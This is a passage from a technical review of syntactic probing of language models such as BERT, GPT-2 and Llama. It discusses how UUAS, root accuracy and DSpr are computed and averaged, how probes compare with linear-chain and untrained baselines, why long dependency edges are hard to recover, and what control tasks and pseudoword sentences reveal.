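Root accuracy is noisier than UUAS because each sentence provides one judgement instead of about 20. The Penn Treebank test set has roughly 2,400 sentences, so the sampling error on a root accuracy of 90 percent is about 0.6 points, three times the error on UUAS. Layers 15 and 16 of the larger BERT differ by 0.7 points, or about 17 sentences, which is too few to rank the layers with confidence. The gaps between trained models and baselines are far too large for sampling error to matter.

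### Combining depth and distance

The root of an undirected tree determines the direction of every edge, since all edges point away from it. One could therefore take the minimum spanning tree from the distance probe and only the root from the depth probe. *Sort by Structure* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) describes DepProbe this way, except that it takes the root from its label classifier. That classifier also classifies each word by its own vector, so it can use the verb shortcut too.

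With this method, root errors lower UAS only slightly, so UAS can be high even when root accuracy is mediocre. If a wrong root is usually one or two edges from the right one, it gives the wrong head to two or three words in a sentence of about 21. Root errors in a tenth of the sentences would then lower UAS by roughly 1 point.

The method of Kulmizev and colleagues uses all the predicted depths, because it only allows edges from a shallower word to a deeper one. It can make errors that don't show up in either probe's scores. Suppose the distance probe recovers all six edges of the example, with *keys* slightly nearer to *rusty* than to *to*. Suppose also that the depth probe finds the root but predicts a slightly smaller depth for *to* than for *keys*. UUAS and root accuracy are both 100 percent, and NSpr is 0.91. But *to* can no longer depend on *keys*, so the method attaches it to *rusty*,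 the nearest shallower word, and UAS falls to 86 percent. Pointing all the distance probe's edges away from the root would have given the correct tree.

Kulmizev and colleagues proposed that future probes learn distance and depth in one transformation. Limisiewicz and Mareček partly did this by training the two probes together, with a shared rotation but separate weights. Joint training hardly changed the depth correlation, which was 0.855, compared with 0.858 for separate training. In layer 16, the distance probe also used 48 of the 62 dimensions that the depth probe used, so the two rely on much of the same information. Because the weights are separate, the predicted distances and depths can still be inconsistent, and Limisiewicz and Mareček use the method of Kulmizev and colleagues to combine them into a directed tree. A probe that they also trained on six further tasks, including word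 position and random trees, still reached 75.7 UAS.

The distance probe's tree may also contain a clue to its own root. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Arias tried to find the root of gold trees without looking at the words, using 995 parallel sentences in each of 21 languages. They ranked words by their centrality in the undirected tree, and every measure beat a random guess. The best measures used the linear positions of a word and its neighbours in the tree. One of them adds up the linear distances from the word to those neighbours. It narrowly fails on the example, with 7 for *keys* and 6 for *rusty*. Centrality generally worked better under UD than under SUD, the reverse of what Kulmizev and colleagues found for their probes' root detection. This difference would be expected if the probes depend partly on recognising auxiliaries, which centrality ignores.

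## Sentence length and the distance between words

UUAS gives every edge the same weight, so a long sentence affects it much more than a short one does, whereas root accuracy counts every sentence equally. Long sentences also contain most of the long edges, which are the hardest to recover, so a single average can hide large differences in what a probe gets right.

### Three ways of averaging

Suppose a test set has two sentences. A probe recovers all 4 edges in the first, which has 5 words, and 20 of the 40 edges in the second, which has 41 words. Pooling the edges gives 24 out of 44, or 55 percent, while averaging the two sentences' scores gives 75 percent.

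UUAS pools the edges. Vigneaux and colleagues do the same for single relations, so that a few short sentences don't dominate a relation's score. Root accuracy averages by sentence, while DSpr and NSpr average within each sentence length first and then across lengths. Applied to the share of edges in the example, the three conventions would give:

| Test set | Pooled | By sentence | By length |
|---|---|---|---|
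| One 5-word and one 41-word sentence | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Nine such 5-word sentences and one 41-word sentence | 74% | 95% | 75% |

Averaging by length gives the long sentence half the weight in both rows, although it is only one of ten sentences in the second. In DSpr, each length gets 1/46 of the weight, divided equally among the sentences of that length. If a test set had 90 sentences of 20 words and 3 of 48 words, each 48-word sentence would count 30 times as much as each 20-word sentence. Sentences just below DSpr's limit of 50 words are rare, so a few of them can change the score.

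This convention keeps DSpr from rising merely because a treebank has many short sentences. Computing DSpr also produces a separate average for each sentence length, which would show directly how well a probe performs on longer sentences, but Hewitt and Manning publish only the overall mean.

The structural probe's training loss divides by squared sentence length, so a pair of words in a 40-word sentence has about one thirty-third of the weight of a pair in a 7-word sentence (49/1,600). UUAS gives the edges of both sentences equal weight.

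The parsing loss that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used instead has no such division. It sums the losses over sentences, so a long sentence with many wrong edges counts for more, as it does in UUAS. This may account for some of the parser's higher UUAS. Their comparison changed both the type of loss and the weighting of sentences, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### How the baselines change with length

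The chance level of 2/n is 40 percent for the 5-word sentence and 5 percent for the 41-word one. Averaging by sentence gives a chance level of 22 percent, while pooling gives 8 percent. A baseline can therefore be compared with a probe's score only if both are averaged the same way.

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, give both chance and the linear chain's score for 20 languages. They used Universal Dependencies treebanks of the same 1,000 sentences in translation, so the content is the same and only the languages differ. Six of the 20 show the pattern:

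| Language | Mean sentence length | Random tree, UUAS (%) | Linear chain, UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 12.5 | 15 | 52 |
| Korean | 14.0 | 13 | 58 |
| Arabic | 17.5 | 11 | 58 |
| English | 17.7 | 10 | 42 |
| Thai | 21.1 | 9 | 56 |
| Japanese | 24.7 | 8 | 48 |

The chance score falls steadily as sentences get longer, but the chain's score depends far more on the language than on sentence length. Arabic and English sentences have nearly the same average length, yet the chain scores 16 points higher in Arabic. Across all 20 languages, the correlation between mean length and the chain's score is only about −0.36.

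Within one language, the chain does best on very short sentences. It is always right on two-word sentences, and on three-word sentences it recovers at least one of the two edges, because only one pair of words is not adjacent. Longer sentences can have longer edges, so the chain's score falls. But a determiner usually stays close to its noun however long the sentence is, so the chain's score should level off well above zero while the chance score keeps falling. A probe's lead over chance can therefore grow with sentence length even if the probe does no better than the chain.

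The score expected by chance also depends on how the tree is built. Hoover and colleagues' main results use projective trees, which have no crossing edges when drawn above the sentence. On the Penn Treebank, this restriction raises the score of a random tree from 9 to 22 percent, because it favours short edges. The structural probe's minimum spanning tree has no such restriction, so 9 percent is the right comparison for it.

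### Published scores by length

Few papers break their scores down by sentence length. Hoover and colleagues note that UUAS is higher for every method on sentences of at most ten words. Klein and Manning's parser, for example, scored 63.7 percent on these sentences and 54.4 percent on the whole corpus.

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) plots both distance scores against sentence length for the seventh layer of the smaller BERT. It compares the structural probe with a probe that measures distance in a curved space, and finds that the curved probe recovers the trees of longer sentences better. A small probe can therefore extract more from the vectors of long sentences than the structural probe does.

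Full parsers also have trouble with long sentences. The system in *Dependency Parsing with the Structuralized Prompt Template* (2025) becomes less accurate as sentences get longer, and it does worse on words late in a sentence. The paper suggests that long sentences are too rare in the training data for the system to learn late positions well. A drop in a probe's accuracy on longer sentences therefore does not by itself show that the probe has reached a limit of the language model.

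Sentence length doesn't explain every difference between treebanks, either. The English Web Treebank averages about 15 words per sentence and the Penn Treebank about 21. Yet all 13 models in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* score lower on the web text than the normally trained models that Vigneaux and colleagues probed on the Penn Treebank. The models, annotation schemes and kinds of text all differ, and together these differences outweigh any advantage from shorter sentences.

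### Neighbouring and longer edges

The distance between two joined words affects the score more directly than the length of their sentence. If a is the share of gold edges that join neighbours, UUAS splits into two parts:

UUAS = a · (share of neighbouring edges recovered) + (1 − a) · (share of longer edges recovered)

In the Penn Treebank test set, 48.9 percent of edges join neighbouring words. Suppose a probe has a UUAS of 81.5 percent and recovers 95 percent of these edges. They contribute 46.5 points to its score, so the remaining 35.0 points come from longer edges. Longer edges make up 51.1 percent of the total, so the probe recovers 69 percent of them. A probe can therefore have a UUAS above 80 percent and still miss nearly a third of the edges that the linear chain doesn't supply.

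The split also changes the size of differences between models. If two models do equally well on edges between neighbouring words, a gap of 5 points in overall UUAS means a gap of about 10 points on longer edges.

Hoover and colleagues measured both parts, although not for a trained probe. They took their trees from the models' own word predictions. For each pair of words, they hid one word and compared the probability that the model gave it with and without the other word visible:

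log p(word i | all other words) − log p(word i | all other words except j)

The value is high when word j makes word i much easier to predict. They added the values for the two directions and chose the projective tree with the largest total. On the Penn Treebank development set, the share of edges recovered was:

| Source of the tree | All edges (%) | Neighbouring (%) | Longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
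| Random projective tree | 22 | 34 | 10 |
| Linear chain | 49 | 100 | 0 |
| Word2vec | 39 | 59 | 19 |
| Larger BERT | 47 | 81 | 13 |
| XLNet, smaller | 45 | 66 | 25 |

The chain, BERT and XLNet are within 4 points of each other overall, but they recover very different edges. BERT is close to chance on longer edges, while XLNet, another transformer of the same period, recovers about twice as many of them as BERT does. Hoover and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. XLNet learns to predict words in many different orders, so it often has to rely on distant words, whereas BERT can usually rely on neighbouring ones.

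These figures don't show how BERT's edges would split under a structural probe. With a trained probe, BERT recovers at least 66 percent of the longer edges, as calculated earlier. Its word predictions and its vectors evidently yield different trees, partly because the probe was trained on gold trees.

A breakdown of UUAS by distance, unlike the overall score, also needs a check on wrong edges, because a tree can have too many short edges and too few long ones. A high recovery rate on neighbouring edges may only mean that a method links neighbours too often. The chain recovers every neighbouring edge, but only 49 percent of the edges it proposes are right. For BERT the figure is 55 percent, since about 72 percent of its edges join neighbours.

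To see how much of the score comes from edge lengths alone, Hoover and colleagues also drew random trees with the same edge lengths as each sentence's gold tree. These trees scored 37 percent, far above chance but below the chain.

### Distance, depth and predictability

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested which edges trained probes recover. They trained the structural probe and the Polar Probe on the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. For each gold edge, they recorded whether the spanning tree contained it. They then compared accuracy by the linear distance between the two words, the depth of the head, and the words' surprisal.

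Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to a word given the words before it, so unexpected words have high surprisal. If probes relied mainly on familiar word combinations, their accuracy should fall when surprisal is high.

In natural text, accuracy fell with linear distance and depth, but surprisal made little or no difference. The three properties may be correlated, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on all three to predict whether the probe would find an edge. Distance and depth remained the strongest predictors. Some of the effect of depth may come from sentence length, because only a fairly long sentence can have an edge ten levels below the root.

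They also generated 80,000 artificial sentences to vary these properties separately. The sentences had one to three levels of nesting, of three types:

| Type | Example with two levels | What changes with more nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | More words and nouns between subject and verb |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Outer subjects move away from their verbs |
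| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Each new verb is deeper but next to its subject |

Simple sentences with adverbs, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", add distance without adding nouns that might be mistaken for the subject. Even in these sentences, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that training on relation types as well as distances makes the Polar Probe rely less on word order.

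The other two sentence types separate the effects of distance and depth. In the centre-embedded example, *mouse* and *moves* are nine positions apart, *cat* and *chases* five, and *fox* and *protects* one. The probes recover the innermost pair best even though it is the deepest in the tree, so distance matters more than depth. Depth still matters when distance stays the same: in right-branching sentences, where every subject is next to its verb, accuracy falls with depth, though it recovers somewhat for the last clause.

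These sentences are a severe test. The probes learned from web text, which has few sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", and people also find three levels of nesting hard to follow. The drop on sentences with only a few adverbs is harder to explain by the difficulty of the sentences.

### One phrase before the verb

A single prepositional phrase can cause the Polar Probe to produce a wrong tree. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big," an example from Diego-Simón and colleagues, the probe tends to link the verb to both nouns, and it produces more wrong trees than correct ones.

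In "The mouse by the cat moves", the Universal Dependencies tree has five edges: The–mouse, mouse–moves, mouse–cat, by–cat and the–cat. If the probe links *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*, it can't also link the two nouns, because a tree has no loops. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe also does worse on the link between the preposition and its noun. If *by* attaches to *mouse* instead, the tree has three correct edges out of five, only one more than the linear chain. The subject-verb edge is still correct, so accuracy on that edge understates the problem.

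Distance only partly explains the error. The probe does worse when both nouns have the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when they differ, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". In the second sentence, the singular verb fits only *mouse*. The vectors therefore carry some information about agreement that helps the probe choose the right noun. Replacing the verb with a form that doesn't agree with the subject makes errors more common. People sometimes make a similar mistake, matching a verb to a nearby noun instead of its subject.

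BERT-large has somewhat less trouble with the prepositional phrase. In Mistral and Llama, each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it, so the vector for *mouse* is the same whichever verb follows. In BERT, both words' vectors can depend on the whole sentence, which may make it easier to link a subject to a distant verb.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* reports more favourable results for similar sentences, with the Polar Probe placing words consistently in short sentences, relative clauses and longer nested sentences. But that analysis averages the positions of words with the same role and shows the most frequent tree for each sentence type. Such averages can look orderly even when many individual sentences have wrong edges.

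Despite these errors, both probes do far better overall than the linear baseline and raw activations, although raw activations match them where subject and verb are adjacent. The lead over the linear baseline matters more. That baseline links only neighbouring words, so the probes must use more than word order to recover long edges as often as they do.

### Scores for each relation

Linear distance varies greatly between grammatical relations. Hoover and colleagues report each relation's mean distance and the chain's score on it, which is the share of its edges that join neighbours. Vigneaux and colleagues report the distance within which nine in ten of its edges fall. Together, their Penn Treebank figures for some common relations are:

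| Relation | Mean distance | Nine in ten within | Joining neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 1.7 | 3 | 52 |
| Object of a preposition | 2.3 | 4 | 30 |
| Direct object | 2.4 | 4 | 21 |
| Relative clause | 4.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Coordinated word | 6.1 | 13 | 3 |
| Clausal complement | 6.9 | 17 | 3 |
| Adverbial clause | 8.7 | 17 | 0 |

Vigneaux and colleagues calculate a separate recovery rate for each relation, which they call the undirected attachment score by label (UASL). UUAS is the average of these rates, weighted by the number of edges in each relation. The structural probe never sees labels during training, so UASL measures how often it recovers the edges of a given relation, not whether it can name the relation.

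They used five models, with one set of probe settings and the same Penn Treebank split. Each model's highest UUAS on the development set was:

| Model | Peak UUAS (%) | Variation between relations explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 81.5 | 74 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 | 61 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 78.3 | 75 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 77.6 | 74 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 | 70 |

Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as *was* in "was sold", are among the easiest relations for BERT. Adverbial clauses ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") are among the hardest. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since the training data has similar numbers of adverbial clauses (6,210) and passive auxiliaries (7,448). BERT generally does better on objects than on subjects, which tend to be further from their verbs.

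In all five models, average accuracy falls steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. Some relations follow a different pattern. For clausal complements, as in "I think he needs cookies", BERT's accuracy hardly changes with distance. This may be because the head is often one of a small set of verbs, such as *say* and *think*, which are easy to recognise even from far away, but Vigneaux and colleagues did not test this explanation.

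They then used regression to predict a relation's score from three properties. For the smaller BERT, the result was:

score = 1.045 − 0.252 · (mean log distance) + 0.163 · (spread of log distance) − 0.082 · (diversity of heads)

The score is a proportion, so 0.1 means 10 percentage points. Assuming natural logarithms, which Vigneaux and colleagues use elsewhere for distance, doubling the length of every edge in a relation lowers its predicted score by about 17 points. The spread is the standard deviation of log distance. Its positive coefficient means that, of two relations with the same mean, the one with more varied distances scores higher. They attribute this to such relations having more short edges. The coefficient should be interpreted cautiously, because the association is negative when the other two properties are left out, and it is not significant for ModernBERT.

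The diversity of heads measures how many different words govern the relation and how different their meanings are. The formula is

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

where p(x) is the share of the relation's edges with head x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two heads' word vectors, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally frequent heads that are unrelated, H is 1 bit. With a similarity of 0.5 it is 0.42, and if their vectors are the same it is 0. Each additional bit lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The result hardly changes when the similarities come from BERT's own vectors instead of separate word embeddings.

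For the smaller BERT, the three properties explain 74 percent of the variation among 42 relations, with common relations counting for more. That figure doesn't apply to the probe's individual errors, because two edges with the same relation get the same prediction even if one joins neighbours and the other spans 15 words.

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. A fully abstract subject relation would look the same whichever verb governed it. But the measurements come from a probe, which gets fewer examples of each head when a relation has varied heads. Some of these relations may also be harder for any parser to attach. The regression can't separate these explanations.

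The study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. It covers only English, where word order is fairly rigid, and distance may matter less in languages with freer order. They trained only one probe for each set of vectors and did not test how stable the results are. They also haven't shown that the models use the information the probes recover.

### Why longer edges are harder

Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the decline with distance. The probes' training data may favour neighbours, the models may encode syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or the models may represent some structures wrongly.

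Most training edges are short. In the 13 treebanks that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used, the median edge spanned 2 positions, and only 6.7 percent spanned more than 10. In a 20-word English sentence, about 49 percent of neighbouring pairs share an edge, but only about 6 percent of other pairs do. When the vectors give little evidence about a pair, the safest prediction is therefore a short tree distance for neighbours and a longer one for other pairs. Dividing by squared sentence length adds to this bias, because long edges occur mostly in long sentences, where each pair has little weight.

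Two results suggest that training is at least part of the cause of the decline. The Polar Probe's accuracy falls more slowly than the structural probe's on the same vectors, so the vectors alone can't determine the rate of decline. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also raised UUAS by changing only the training loss, although they did not report whether the gain was in short or long edges.

The curved probe of Chen and colleagues is the best evidence for a non-linear code. It uses hyperbolic space, which expands exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. For the smaller BERT, the probe raised UUAS from 79.8 to 83.7 with only 64 dimensions, and it did especially well on relations with long edges. Unlike White and colleagues' kernel, it can change the order of the distances without changing the linear map, because the distance between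 two words also depends on how far each is from the centre.

The gain may still come from a better probe. Chen and colleagues argue against this by showing that the curved probe does no better on non-contextual embeddings (25.8 percent, compared with 26.8 for the structural probe) or on a baseline with only word positions. But their main comparison leaves out the untrained recurrent network, the strongest of Hewitt and Manning's baselines. If the curved probe also gained 4 points there, its advantage on BERT would be weak evidence of how BERT encodes syntax. Flat space doesn't obviously lack room for the trees either, since squared distances in 64 dimensions can represent any tree of up to 65 words exactly.

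The models also seem to contribute. BERT-large handles an intervening phrase better than the two left-to-right models do, although the probes for all three were trained on the same treebank. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are more likely to yield long edges, again with the same training data. The skew towards neighbours alone shouldn't produce these differences between models and layers. But a lower score in one layer doesn't prove that the structure is missing there, because it may only be harder to extract with a linear map.

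Full parsers also have difficulty with long edges. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that both their linear probe and a parser that fine-tunes BERT made large errors on the longest edges, which they attribute to those edges being rare and difficult. The parser also outperformed the probe on edges within five positions, where most edges are, so the probe's shortcomings are not confined to long distances.

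Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences that contain more long and deeply nested edges. If the same kind of linear probe, trained this way, recovered many more long edges in ordinary text, the earlier failures would be largely due to the training data. Better scores on the controlled sentences alone would be less informative, because a probe could learn the few patterns used to generate them.

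## What a high score shows about the representation

Hewitt and Manning's best UUAS was 82.5 percent, for the larger BERT. They took their results as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded" in the vectors of ELMo and BERT, but that score is well short of recovering entire trees. It also comes from a probe trained on gold trees and tested on ordinary, meaningful sentences, and it doesn't show whether BERT uses the structure.

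### The gain over a baseline

One way to take a baseline into account is to ask how much of the room above it a model covers:

gain = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The linear chain's UUAS of 48.9 leaves 51.1 points of room. The larger BERT covers 33.6 of them, or 66 percent. The untrained recurrent network leaves 40.2 points, of which BERT covers 22.7, or 56 percent. The same calculation for all four scores, using ELMo's first layer and layer 15 of the larger BERT, gives:

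| Score | ELMo over untrained network | Larger BERT over untrained network | Larger BERT over linear order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUAS | 43% | 56% | 66% |
| DSpr | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| Root accuracy | 62% | 70% | 89% |
| NSpr | 48% | 52% | 84% |

The ELMo column is the cleanest comparison because the untrained network is modelled on ELMo. In that column, training on text closes less than half of the gap on three of the four scores.

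A perfect score may be too high a standard, since the full parser that Sinha and colleagues used reached only about 95 UAS on the same treebank. With a ceiling of 95 instead of 100, the larger BERT's gain in UUAS rises to 73 percent of the possible gain over the chain and 64 percent of the possible gain over the untrained network. On all these figures the trained models score far above the baselines, but a good part of the 82.5 percent doesn't depend on what BERT learned.

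### How many trees are entirely right

If each edge had an 82.5 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a tree with 20 edges would be entirely right with probability 0.825²⁰, or about 2 percent. The six-edge tree for "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" would be entirely right 32 percent of the time. At 95 percent per edge, a 20-edge tree would be entirely right 36 percent of the time.

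But errors are not independent. Some sentences are easier than others, which raises the share of perfect trees. Suppose a probe recovers 95 percent of the edges in half of the sentences and 70 percent in the other half. The average is still 82.5 percent, but about 18 percent of the 20-edge trees are perfect. Differences between edges within a sentence lower the share. If the probe had a 95 percent chance of recovering each of ten edges in every sentence and a 70 percent chance for each of the other ten, only 1.7 percent of the trees would be perfect.

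UUAS alone barely constrains the share of trees that are recovered perfectly. For 20-edge sentences, a score of 82.5 could mean three or four errors in every tree, or perfect trees for 82.5 percent of sentences and no correct edges in the rest. BERT's true share is probably well above 2 percent because the test set also contains short sentences, but most of its longer trees very likely have at least one wrong edge. Hewitt and Manning's results table doesn't include the share of perfect trees, but anyone with the recovered trees could calculate it.

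Hewitt and Manning complain that earlier methods did not test whether models represent syntax trees "in their entirety". The phrase may refer to how much of the tree the probe has to reproduce, since their own probe has to fit the distance between every pair of words, and not to how accurately it does so. They also write that the models embed parse trees "with high consistency", which is easier to defend. Their results support the claim that the vectors contain an approximate version of the whole tree, but don't support the stronger claim that they contain the exact tree of a typical sentence.

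Even a probe with a perfect score would recover only part of what a dependency grammar describes. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) points out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions or labels, but just over a billion with a root and 36 possible relations. Some of the 125 trees are also more common than others, so a probe can score somewhat higher by preferring the common shapes.

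### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe trained on thousands of gold trees might succeed by memorising facts about words. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on a task with arbitrary answers in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task for dependency edges randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If *cabinet* gets the third rule, it attaches to *rusty* in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", and to the last word of any other sentence. No language model can have learned these rules from text, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its rule.

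Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real edges minus its accuracy on the control task. They used the Penn Treebank to test a bilinear probe, which scores each candidate head with a single matrix, and a small neural network probe with one hidden layer. In the results below, the control accuracy is the accuracy on real edges minus the published selectivity.

| Vectors | Probe | Real edges (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
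|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | bilinear | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | bilinear | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| Untrained network | bilinear | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | small network | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| Untrained network | small network | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |

Both probes can memorise thousands of arbitrary rules, so high accuracy on real edges doesn't by itself show that the vectors contain trees. (The paper's text credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7 at default settings, but its table gives 6.6 there and 16.7 with dropout.)

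Low selectivity doesn't show that a probe's success on real edges comes from memory. With the bilinear probe, ELMo's first layer scores 10 points higher than the untrained network on real edges but about 1 point lower on the control task, so easier memorisation can't explain the gain. Word identity also helps much less with real edges than with the control task. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained a small network on ELMo's non-contextual embeddings, and it reached 76 percent accuracy on the control task but only 37 percent on real edges.

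Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, and their control task doesn't suit it. The task sometimes requires a word to attach to itself, which distances can't represent because a word's distance to itself is always zero. The baselines still give some idea of the structural probe's capacity. From an untrained network, it recovers 59.8 percent of edges, while the bilinear probe, which also has to get the direction right, picks the correct head for 79.9 percent of words. The two figures come from different parts of the treebank and may differ in their treatment of punctuation, but the 20-point gap suggests that the structural probe is much less able than the bilinear probe to learn parsing from word identity and random context.

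The probe also needs few dimensions. With 64 rows instead of 1,024, its matrix B has only about 65,500 entries. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about memorisation, but low dimensionality alone doesn't distinguish syntax from arbitrary rules. Hernandez and Andreas looked for the smallest number of dimensions that let a small network come within 5 points of its best accuracy. In the eighth layer of the smaller BERT, the network needed 13 dimensions for real edges and 12 for the control task. They suspect the edge control is too easy because it has only three rules. The difference was clear for relation types, where 5 dimensions gave 90 percent accuracy on the real labels and 64 gave only 25 percent on random ones.

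Others object to control tasks in general. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random answer makes the task unlike language. In a control task for parts of speech, *love* is always a noun or always a verb, so a model does best by only memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random answers. Its own method scored 74 percent on randomly assigned parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends checking selectivity.

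For the structural probe, the untrained network seems a more useful control than random rules, because it differs from ELMo mainly in what the recurrent layer has learned.

### What the vectors add to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score can understate what a model contributes. Suppose a sample has 100 edges, of which the untrained network recovers 60 and BERT recovers 82. The difference is 22, but if only 50 edges are recovered by both, BERT recovers 32 that the untrained network misses.

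Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a method for this situation. They train one probe on the baseline's vectors together with the model's vectors, and another on the baseline's vectors together with zeros:

Perf([baseline; model]) − Perf([baseline; 0])

The first probe can use the information in the baseline and use the model only for the rest, so the model is not penalized for lacking information that the baseline already has.

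The results are measured in bits, as the reduction in a linear probe's uncertainty about the right answer. Conditioned on ELMo's non-contextual embeddings, the first layer adds 1.00 bits about the relation between a word and its head, and the second adds 0.87. Simply subtracting the embeddings' score from each layer's score gives 0.99 and 0.81. The second layer therefore adds slightly more information than subtraction suggests, and the gap between the layers is smaller. Conditioning on the embeddings also reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers for dependency relations. The effect was clearer for parts of speech, where information that was not in the embeddings persisted into much deeper layers.

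Hewitt and colleagues did not apply the method to tree distances, but the same reasoning applies to the 2019 scores. A structural probe on the combined vectors could give zero weight to the baseline's half, so its best training loss can't be higher than with BERT alone. The 22.7-point gap between BERT and the untrained network is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate what BERT adds. This isn't guaranteed, because UUAS is not the training loss, and the gap would still reflect only what a linear probe can use.

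Conditional probing also leaves open what kind of information a contextual model adds to a word's vector. The model may add syntax, but it also adds aspects of meaning, such as which of two nouns is the more likely subject of *bark*.

### Sentences made of pseudowords

To separate the two, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which have English grammar but largely invented words. They took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. Each pseudoword had the ending that the original word's grammatical form required. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" might become "The glorps to the brimp are snarve". The word order, function words such as *the* and *to*, and the gold tree stay the same.

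The probes trained only on normal sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with two probes: the structural probe, which they scored by DSpr, and the same map trained with the perceptron loss, which they scored by UUAS. They compared the models with several baselines that know no syntax:

- the linear chain
- a "majority" tree, built for each sentence length from the edges most common between those positions in the training data
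- each model's input embeddings
- separate non-contextual embeddings combined with BERT's position vectors

Every model did worse on the pseudowords. With the perceptron loss, UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, but all three models still scored higher than the baselines. BERT scored 20.4 points higher than the non-contextual embeddings with positions.

With the structural probe, BERT's lead in DSpr over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53 percent, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017, or by 77 percent. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584. The percentages make the decline look larger than it is because the leads were already small. A fixed tree for each sentence length orders distances fairly well. The majority tree ignores the words, so its score doesn't change, and BERT's own DSpr fell by only 0.041.

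Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, so researchers should not cite the scores as evidence about syntax alone. They draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models have learned. The probes' training data contained no pseudowords. A probe trained on sentences with pseudowords might do better, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough pseudowords to train one.

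The drop also has other possible causes. Pseudowords lack grammatical patterns of use as well as meaning. English speakers know that *give* often takes two objects and that *rely* goes with *on*, and this knowledge is arguably part of syntax. The models also split unfamiliar strings such as pseudowords into pieces, and when they did, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's vector. In GPT-2, that vector depends only on the text up to that piece, so it can't reflect the word's ending, which often shows whether the word is a noun or a verb. In BERT and RoBERTa, the vector can also depend on the later pieces, which may be one reason GPT-2 did worst.

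BERT's remaining lead in UUAS is the best evidence in the models' favour. Without familiar content words, the probe has to rely on function words, endings and word order, and BERT's vectors still let it recover far more edges than the baselines do. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, 2024) reports a similar result for the labelled probe of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, which lost some accuracy on grammatical but nonsensical sentences but kept most of its performance. The paper also reports that accuracy fell more for models that read only from left to right than for models that see the whole sentence, and more for edges than for labels.

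These results are compatible with the finding of Diego-Simón and colleagues that surprisal hardly affects whether a probe recovers an edge, because a surprising word is usually still a known word. In "The dog chased the invoice", *invoice* is unexpected, but a model has seen it often enough to treat it as a noun. It has no such knowledge of a pseudoword. The probes may therefore depend on recognising individual words but not much on familiar combinations of them. Surprisal is also only a rough guide to whether meaning helps, since an unexpected word can make clear where a phrase attaches and a predictable one can fail to.

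### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If tree distances guide a language model's behaviour, one might expect models with higher probe scores to make better grammatical choices. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A pair might contrast "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" with "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

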